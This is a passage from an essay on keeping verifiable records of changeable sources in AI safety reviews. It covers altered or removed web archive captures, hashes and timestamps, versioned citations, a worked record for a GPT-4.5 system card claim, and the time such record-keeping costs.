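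An archive can also remove a capture after a reviewer has cited it. Sims notes in *Wikipedia may remove nearly 700,000 links after Archive.today DDoS fallout* that the Internet Archive complies with takedown requests. If Larkfield asked the Internet Archive to remove every capture of the company's website, the reviewer's archive link could fail even though the original page still worked. The copy may still exist after such a request. WebCite moved pages to a closed archive after a valid copyright complaint and charged $200 for access to up to five of them in legal disputes.

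### Altered captures at archive.today

archive.today ignores robots.txt, so it often has pages that other archives lack. In 2023, the blogger Jani Patokallio published an investigation into who ran it. According to TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack*, the operator later demanded that he remove the post. After that, a page on which archive.today's visitors had to prove they were human began making their browsers send repeated requests to his blog. The aim of such an attack is to overwhelm a website with traffic.

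heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that Wikipedia's editors then found a worse problem for anyone who relies on archived pages, evidence that the operator had deliberately altered captures to discredit Patokallio. In captures of someone else's blog post, his name had apparently replaced another person's, so he seemed to have written comments there. According to a copy of a Tom's Hardware report on 3DTested, someone has since reversed the alterations. If so, a reader who opens those captures today would see no sign of the changes, just as with a silent edit on a company's website.

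On 20 February 2026, the English-language Wikipedia banned links to archive.today. TechRadar reports more than 695,000 such links, and The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports almost 690,000. Sims gives 659,000, which may be 695,000 with two digits swapped.

The main objection to the ban was that many cited sources had no other archived copy. The Signpost reports that some editors discussed copying the captures to Wikipedia's own platform without their JavaScript, the code that runs in a reader's browser. That would have stopped the attack and kept the text available, but it would also have preserved any alterations to the captures and published them under Wikipedia's name.

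The known alterations to archive.today's captures all relate to one personal feud, and there is no sign that anyone changed a capture of an AI company's policy. Most of the site's captures are probably accurate, but an outsider can't tell which ones are. The site doesn't store captures as WARC files, and users can't download those made since late November 2019. It does keep a screenshot of each page, but the same operator controls both the screenshot and the capture.

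### Changing what a capture displays

An outsider may also be able to change what readers see without breaking into the archive. In *Rewriting History* (2017), the security researchers Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated such attacks on the Wayback Machine.

One attack exploits how playback combines files from different dates. Suppose an old page on Larkfield's website loads a script from another company's address, and the archive saved the page but never the script. Years later, someone buys that address, publishes a new script there and has the archive save it. The playback software uses the archived copy of the script closest in date to the old page, and the new script is the only copy. It runs inside the old page and can replace a sentence, so the reader sees the altered text under the old date.

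The stored code of Larkfield's page hasn't changed, so a reader can detect the attack by inspecting that code or by opening the capture with scripts turned off. The attack works only on pages that load something the attacker can supply. Lerner and colleagues showed that it was possible but did not show that anyone had used it against a cited source, and the Internet Archive may have fixed some of the weaknesses since 2017. Still, for an important claim about wording, a reviewer should check the stored text as well as the displayed page.

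### What two archives, a hash and a timestamp add

Saving a page in two archives protects against an outage at one and against an operator who alters captures. The archives need different operators, and each has to fetch the page from the original website. If archive.today copies a capture from the Wayback Machine, for instance, the copy will repeat any mistake in that capture. Two archives are less help against takedowns, since the page's owner can ask both to remove it.

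A local file stays readable even if both archives fail. A hash printed in the review can show that the file has not changed since publication, but not where it came from or whether someone edited it earlier.

A trusted timestamp helps show that the file existed at a given time. The reviewer sends the file's hash to a timestamp authority, an organisation that adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority receives only the hash, so the file stays private. Later, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. The reviewer should also save the authority's certificate, because the signature may be hard to verify after the certificate expires.

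If Larkfield denied in September that it had ever made the promise, these records would answer different parts of the denial.

| What the reviewer has | What it shows | What Larkfield could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| A local file | The reviewer has a copy with the sentence. | The reviewer wrote the sentence in September. |
| The file and a timestamp from 3 March | The copy existed by 3 March. | The reviewer wrote the sentence in March. |
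| A capture in one archive | An outside organisation received the sentence from Larkfield's address. | The archive altered the capture. |
| Separate captures in two archives | Two outside organisations received the sentence. | The page had the sentence only briefly, or by mistake. |

The argument in the last row may be true. Captures can show that the sentence was on the page, but not that Larkfield meant it as a promise.

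Two captures of the same page may have different hashes, partly because an archive can add its own code to the page, so reviewers should compare the passage they cite.

### What a review may keep and share

Copyright rules differ between countries, but a review can usually quote the sentence that supports its claim. The UK has an exception for quotation, and the US has the broader doctrine of fair use. Printing a hash should not raise a copyright problem, because a hash reproduces none of the text.

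The law is less clear on whether a team may keep or publish the whole page. WebCite relied on fair use and an implied licence, arguing that website owners who did not opt out of archiving had in effect given permission. In 2006, a federal court in Nevada accepted a similar argument about the copies of web pages that Google kept for its search engine. But that was a trial court's decision about one search engine, and courts have not always sided with archives. Engadget notes a 2023 ruling that the Internet Archive violated copyright law by lending ebooks. That case was about whole books rather than web pages, but it shows that a library's public purpose does not make all sharing lawful.

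National libraries face similar limits. The German National Library generally makes the online publications it has collected available only in its reading rooms, because it lacks the licences to put them online.

A cautious team could print the passage and the hash, link to a public capture, and keep the full file for auditors. Perma.cc suits this arrangement because it lets an organisation make a capture private, but readers outside the organisation then can't open it. The team can publish the full copy if the licence allows it. A Creative Commons Attribution licence, for example, lets anyone share a post if they credit the author. US law gives no copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their job, so a review published in the US could probably reprint the FTC's deleted staff posts in full.

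### Identifiers and declared versions for blogs

Publishers could spare reviewers much of this work by keeping old versions themselves. *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure* (Ochsner and Pampel, 2026) proposes how scholarly blogs could do so. Its 13 requirements are based on an analysis of 866 German blogs, interviews with 13 bloggers, and comments from bloggers and librarians.

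Two of these would directly help someone checking a citation. Every post would have its own DOI. Bloggers would also have to label a post as a new version after a substantial revision, a formal correction, a change in response to peer review, or a change to an image or audio file. The blog's feed, a list of posts that other software can read, would link each version to the one before. Feeds currently have no standard way to indicate a version.

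This would have made the forum posts in earlier examples much easier to cite, but it depends on bloggers declaring their edits. A blogger might not consider removing one sentence a substantial edit, even if a review had quoted it. The proposal also requires that people be able to have their data deleted at any time, so a DOI might eventually lead to a notice instead of a post.

Ochsner and Pampel want archives to include a blog only with the blogger's consent and under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Those conditions protect writers, but they would exclude many of the company posts that reviewers most need to preserve. The bloggers they interviewed wanted both control over what archives keep and safeguards against later alteration. These aims can conflict, since an author who controls what an archive keeps can remove an embarrassing post.

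Rogue Scholar, a blog archive that opened in 2023, listed 171 blogs by October 2025. It gives each post a DOI and has the blogs saved through the Internet Archive's subscription service, so a reader has two places to look. An AI safety researcher with a personal blog could apply to join if the blog meets its licence and feed requirements. But specialist archives can close, as WebCite did. The repository of BlogForever, an earlier EU-funded project, is no longer available.

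AI companies could adopt declared versions without joining any archive. OpenAI, for instance, could keep each edition of a system card at a separate web address and link it to the previous one. A reader who noticed that a sentence had disappeared could then open the earlier edition on OpenAI's website, and the company could hardly dispute having published it.

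## What the cases share, and how to record a source so it can be checked

Few publishers keep every old version of a page, so reviewers have to keep their own record of what they read. The table compares ten sources from earlier sections.

| Source | Who changed what | Notice of the change | Where the old text is | What would have preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC blog posts on AI | The agency removed them. | None reported | In outside copies, if any | A capture |
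| GPT-4.5 system card | OpenAI removed a sentence. | None on the card's web page | In outside copies | A capture of the PDF |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic rewrote it. | Version numbers and a changelog | On Anthropic's website | The version number and a saved PDF |
| OpenAI's general safety page | OpenAI removed three sentences, according to a tracker. | None reported | With the tracker, for subscribers | A capture |
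| ARC-AGI-3 paper | ARC Prize changed the scores. | A changelog | On arXiv | The arXiv version number |
| *The 17% Gap* | İlter rejected his main result. | An explanation in the new version | On arXiv | The arXiv version number |
| METR's time horizons | METR corrected its calculation. | A separate note | In METR's January post | A dated copy of the results page |
| Toner-Rodgers's preprint | arXiv's administrators withdrew it. | A notice with the reason | Probably on arXiv, as version 1 | The version number and a saved PDF |
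| Roko's post | Yudkowsky deleted it. | Unclear | On other websites | A capture |
| WizardLM-2 model card | Microsoft researchers removed it with the model. | An apology afterwards | In outside copies, if any | A saved copy of the card |

A copy saved on the day the reviewer read the source would have been enough to check it in all ten cases, but a version number in at most four.

A notice doesn't mean that the old text is still available. The WizardLM team explained why it had removed the model, but the original card disappeared too. OpenAI put no notice on its web page for the GPT-4.5 card, yet several people kept the original. Somebody noticed each of these ten changes. People are less likely to have saved the old text when nobody notices a change, so the table probably overstates how often old text survives.

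### One complete record

The claim that OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model needs a full record because the current card no longer supports it. Most entries in that record come from OpenAI's original PDF, but the entry on current status relies on two outside sources, Kahn in Fortune (2025) and Interconnects.

A third report, Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, is a repost of a TechCrunch article. According to an update marked 2:40 p.m. Pacific Time, OpenAI removed the line hours after the release. If the update dates from launch day, the line was gone by 5:40 p.m. Eastern Time, almost three hours before the time on Kahn's article. A reviewer should find TechCrunch's own page before relying on this timing.

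| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In one version of its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI described the model as not a frontier model. |
| Exact passage | "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (start of section 4, page 7; the saved copy has the rest of the sentence) |
| Version | Original PDF, no version number, cover date 27 February 2025 |
| Date published | 27 February 2025 |
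| Date accessed | 27 February 2025 (date of the stored copy; hour unknown) |
| Address | The PDF's full address on OpenAI's file server, and the address of the card's web page |
| First capture | PDF from OpenAI's file server |
| Second capture | Readwise's text copy |
| File hash | Missing; compute it from the first capture |
| Model version | GPT-4.5 research preview; the card gives no dated snapshot |
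| Current status | OpenAI removed the passage within hours. The card's web page had no notice on 18 June 2026. Nobody on the team has compared the revised PDF. |

A hash computed in October 2026 can't fully make up for the missing one, because it can't show that the file is the one OpenAI published 20 months earlier. But the reviewer can compare it with the hash of the copy of OpenAI's PDF on Hugging Face. If the two match, the Hugging Face copy can serve as another capture.

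The model version matters a lot for a test result, but little for a claim about what OpenAI called its model. The GPT-4.5 card gives a time horizon of around 30 minutes, from METR's tests. OpenAI explains in the same card that METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model from before its release, and had access to it for seven days. A record of this result should therefore name the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI (2026) writes in the GPT-5.5 card that it generally treats that model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. A reviewer who cites one of these results for the Pro model needs to record which of the two models OpenAI tested.

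### The procedure

1. Save the source when it enters the review. Save the PDF as well as the page that links to it, submit both to a web archive, compute the hash, and copy the passage with its page or section number. For a document that came out the same day, note the hour.
2. Pin the version. Use the arXiv version number, the commit identifier, or the policy's version number and date. If the source has none of these, write "no version number" so that later readers know nobody forgot it.
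3. Recheck shortly before publication. Somebody who didn't make the record should open the address, compare the passage, and look for a newer version, a correction or a withdrawal.
4. Recheck at each update of the review, starting with the sources that matter most to its conclusions.
5. Log the result, even if nothing has changed. Give the date, what the checker found and what the team decided, and leave earlier entries in place.

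Some reviewers already save sources this early. For *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts*, a systematic review in development policy, the team downloaded every document from its website searches that looked relevant. It then created a record with the title, authors, year, publisher and address, and attached the full text. The team did this before deciding whether to include the document, which is safer still. WizardLM-2's card was online for only hours, so a reviewer who waited a day to assess it would have been too late to save a copy.

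The team should do its pre-publication check as late as it can. ARC Prize revised its paper after 24 days. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy three weeks after the *International AI Safety Report* came out, so even a perfect final check would soon have been out of date.

### What to do when a source has changed

| Outcome | What to do with the claim | What to record or publish |
|---|---|---|
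| Cosmetic change | Keep it. | Log the new hash and the reason it changed. |
| Change to the cited passage | If the claim is about what the source stated, keep it in the past tense and add that the text has changed. If the claim is about the world, reassess it using the new version. | Save the new version beside the old one. Publish a correction if the claim or a conclusion changes. |
| Withdrawal | Read the reason. If it casts doubt on the evidence, stop using the finding and recheck everything that depended on it. If the document has only moved or merged with another, update the reference. | Log the notice. Publish a correction if the review loses a finding. |
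| Disappearance | Look for a new address and try the old one again two weeks later. Keep the claim if a saved copy supports it. If there is no copy, don't let a conclusion rest on it alone. | Tell readers that the original is no longer online and where they can see a copy. |

Cosmetic changes can be frequent. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded three changes to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card, on 2, 5 and 9 September 2026, each mainly to links.

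The summary of the first change could still alarm a reviewer because it lists a statement about precautions against biological harm as one of two modified sentences, even though it describes the substance as unchanged. The software may have treated the statement and the links after it as one block of text. A reviewer could check whether the wording changed in a minute by comparing the saved passage with the current one.

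Changes are harder to handle when the cited passage stays the same but something it depends on changes. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card to add information about safeguards for API customers. A quotation from an older paragraph about safeguards might still match the card word for word but now describe only some of the safeguards. If a definition, method or exception that the claim relies on changes, the team should treat it as a change to the cited passage.

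### What existing guidance requires

Good practice in systematic reviews already includes much of this work. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) extended the PRISMA checklist with 16 items on reporting literature searches. Reviewers should list the websites they searched, with addresses, and explain how they searched them. They should also report how they updated each search and when they last ran it, ideally less than six months before publication.

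Rethlefsen and colleagues also recommend depositing the search documentation in a permanent archive that provides a DOI, because the extra files on a journal's website may disappear. But none of the 16 items covers keeping a copy of each web page the review cites, so they don't fill the gap in the main PRISMA checklist.

The guidance on grey literature (reports and other documents that commercial publishers don't control) also focuses on how reviewers find documents. *Searching for studies*, a guide for the Campbell Collaboration's reviews of social policy, asks reviewers to report each website's name and address, the date and the search strategy. It accepts that others probably can't replicate such searches. One reason, according to *Web searching for systematic reviews*, is that websites' content and addresses change. *Exploring issues in the conduct of website searching and other online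 sources* proposes a way to record website searches.

Cochrane comes closest to asking for the kind of record described here. In a technical supplement to its handbook, Cochrane (2024) advises reviewers to keep a permanent record of relevant studies they find on the web, because a website's editor can change or delete them at any time. It also advises filing local copies of possibly relevant journal articles and their supplementary material, within copyright law, even if the journal is free. Cochrane doesn't specify what the permanent record of a web study should contain. A team could follow the advice by saving the file, and could also record the passage, version, hash and status so that outsiders can check the claim.

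### The labour for 400 sources

A review of 400 sources in the same proportions as the 40 sampled from the *International AI Safety Report* would cite 130 company documents and other web sources, 170 preprints, and 100 journal and conference papers.

The times below are assumptions. Making a full record takes 12 minutes for a web source, 6 for a preprint and 3 for a published paper, which comes to 48 hours for all the sources. Rechecking takes 3 minutes per source, or 20 hours in total. If 20 sources have changed in ways that might affect a claim, and each takes half an hour to investigate, that adds 10 hours. The total is 78 hours, just under two 40-hour weeks for one person.

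The team can save time by making full records only for sources that a conclusion depends on. A source meets this test if a sentence in the summary would have to change if the source turned out to be wrong or disappeared. The Toner-Rodgers preprint would have met it in the congressional briefing, where it was the only study on one side of a disagreement.

Suppose 60 of the 400 sources meet the test. The team spends 15 minutes on each, including a second capture and a trusted timestamp, and 3 minutes on each of the other 340 to save a copy and note the version. Before publication, a person spends 3 hours rechecking the 60. A program checks the rest and flags 50, which a person reviews for 3 minutes each. Five of the 60 need a longer investigation.

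| Task | Full records for all 400 | Full records for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the records | 48 hours | 32 hours |
| Recheck before publication | 20 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Investigate changes | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Total | 78 hours | 40 hours |

The saving is larger in a living review. At the same rates, each later round of checks would take 30 hours with full records for every source but 8 hours with the smaller set. These figures exclude the time to set up the program. If every task took twice as long as assumed, the smaller plan would need 80 hours.

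The 340 sources still need a saved copy, because a minor source may become important later. A reviewer can add the exact passage and a fuller description to the record months afterwards, but can't save a page that has already disappeared. Among the 60, the team should start with company pages that have no version number, since these are the easiest to change without anyone noticing.

### The version read or the latest version

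Reviewers disagree about whether to cite the version they read or the newest one. Citing the version they read lets an auditor see the evidence the team judged. If the reference opens the newest version instead, the claim may rest on a text that nobody on the team has seen.

Citing the latest version instead helps policymakers. Most want the best current evidence, and few will check whether a paper has a newer version. A link to version 1 of *The 17% Gap* would lead them to a result its author has rejected. An arXiv link without a version number would show them the correction, even if the reviewers didn't know about it.

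This disagreement matters less if the team reads the latest version just before publication. If the claim still holds, the team can cite that version and satisfy both sides. If it no longer holds, the right choice depends on what the team is trying to show. The team needs the version that contained the promise to show what a company once promised, but it needs the corrected result to report how often surveys contain fabricated references.

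After publication, the newest version may change again. A review can then keep its original reference and add a dated status line beside it. For İlter's paper, the entry might read:

> Version 1 (January 2026) reported that 17.0% of references matched no document. The author has since attributed most of this to errors in his software and now reports that 0.14% were fabricated. We rely on the later result.

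Without the last sentence, a reader might think that researchers disagree about whether the figure is 17.0% or 0.14%. Giving both versions makes the reference list longer, so it is best reserved for sources whose versions differ on the cited point.

### Exact citations that are out of date

A review might cite the April version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper for a best score of 0.50%, with the right version number, two captures and a matching hash. Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The record would still prove what the paper reported, but a policymaker who used the 0.50% to judge current AI systems would badly underestimate them.

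In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. For each study, he counted the days from the release of the newest model it tested to when the study appeared.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Median age of the newest model, all 40 studies | 281 days |
| Median for the 25 journal articles | 395 days |
| Median for the 14 preprints | 56 days |
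| Studies that tested a model family with a newer release already available | 35 of 40 |
| Studies that identified the exact model version | 7 of 40 |
| Studies that clearly repeated some or all of the tests on a successor | 3 of 40 |

The ages understate the problem in one respect, because Iacono used the newest model in each study even if most of the analysis relied on older ones. Preprints were usually more current, but the newest models tested in three that appeared on 15 July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old, so a recent paper doesn't necessarily contain recent evidence.

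Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random and coded them alone, so the counts can't show how common the problem is across the field. He also produced the paper in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at almost every stage, including the search and calculations. But he published his coding for every study, so readers can check it.

In the audit, Iacono also found no precise identifier for the model in 33 of the 40 studies. A reviewer could record the exact version of such a paper and still not know which system produced its results, particularly if the researchers wrote only "ChatGPT", a product whose underlying model changes.

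An old result may still be right. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", which is how well a conclusion holds after models and products change. He proposes four types of claim, but nobody has yet tested whether reviewers can apply them consistently. The examples here are illustrations.

| Type of claim | Example | When it may need rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | No model scores above 1% on a benchmark. | After each major release |
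| Behaviour of a product | A chatbot refuses a certain kind of request. | After a change to the model, product or usage policy |
| Pattern of errors | Models make more mistakes on longer tasks. | After a successor may have changed the pattern |
| Effect on people or institutions | AI tools help new employees more than experienced ones. | Often less frequently, unless the effect depends on what the tool can do |

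New models can make a claim about current abilities outdated, such as "The best models score below 1%", but they don't affect a claim about what OpenAI wrote in February 2025. Claims about current abilities therefore need regular updates unless the reviewer turns them into dated statements about named models. The evidence record for these claims should include the date of the test and a date or event that will prompt the next check.

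Iacono also suggests that researchers repeat a small set of carefully chosen cases on a newer model when a claim is important and likely to change. Most review teams can't run such tests, but they can search for published results on newer models. He recommends adding the new result as a dated update and leaving the original analysis in place, so that readers can see how the conclusion changed.

### Cost and false assurance

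Small teams may not have 40 hours for records, and a researcher with a week to write a briefing probably doesn't. But if the briefing's summary relies on five sources, full records for those five would take an hour and a quarter, at 15 minutes each. Teams that cite the same system cards could also share their records and captures, although each team would still have to check that the passage supports its own claim.

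A more serious worry is that careful records will make weak evidence look strong. The review can reduce this risk by recording in separate entries whether the source contains the claim and whether independent researchers have reproduced the finding. For many AI safety results, the second entry would be "no".

Teams may also fill in the fields without doing the checks, and experience with the 2009 PRISMA checklist gives some reason to worry about this. Rethlefsen and colleagues report that compliance with its items on literature searches was low, and that reviews citing PRISMA showed only slight signs of better reporting, which were not statistically significant. Even among reviews with librarians as authors, one study found that searches were reproducible only 64% of the time.

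A review team can test its records by asking an outsider to check a random sample against the saved files. If the outsider finds no errors in 20 records, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 error-free records, the upper limit is about 5%. The outsider could check every record for the sources that the review's conclusions depend on, so the team wouldn't need to estimate an error rate for those.
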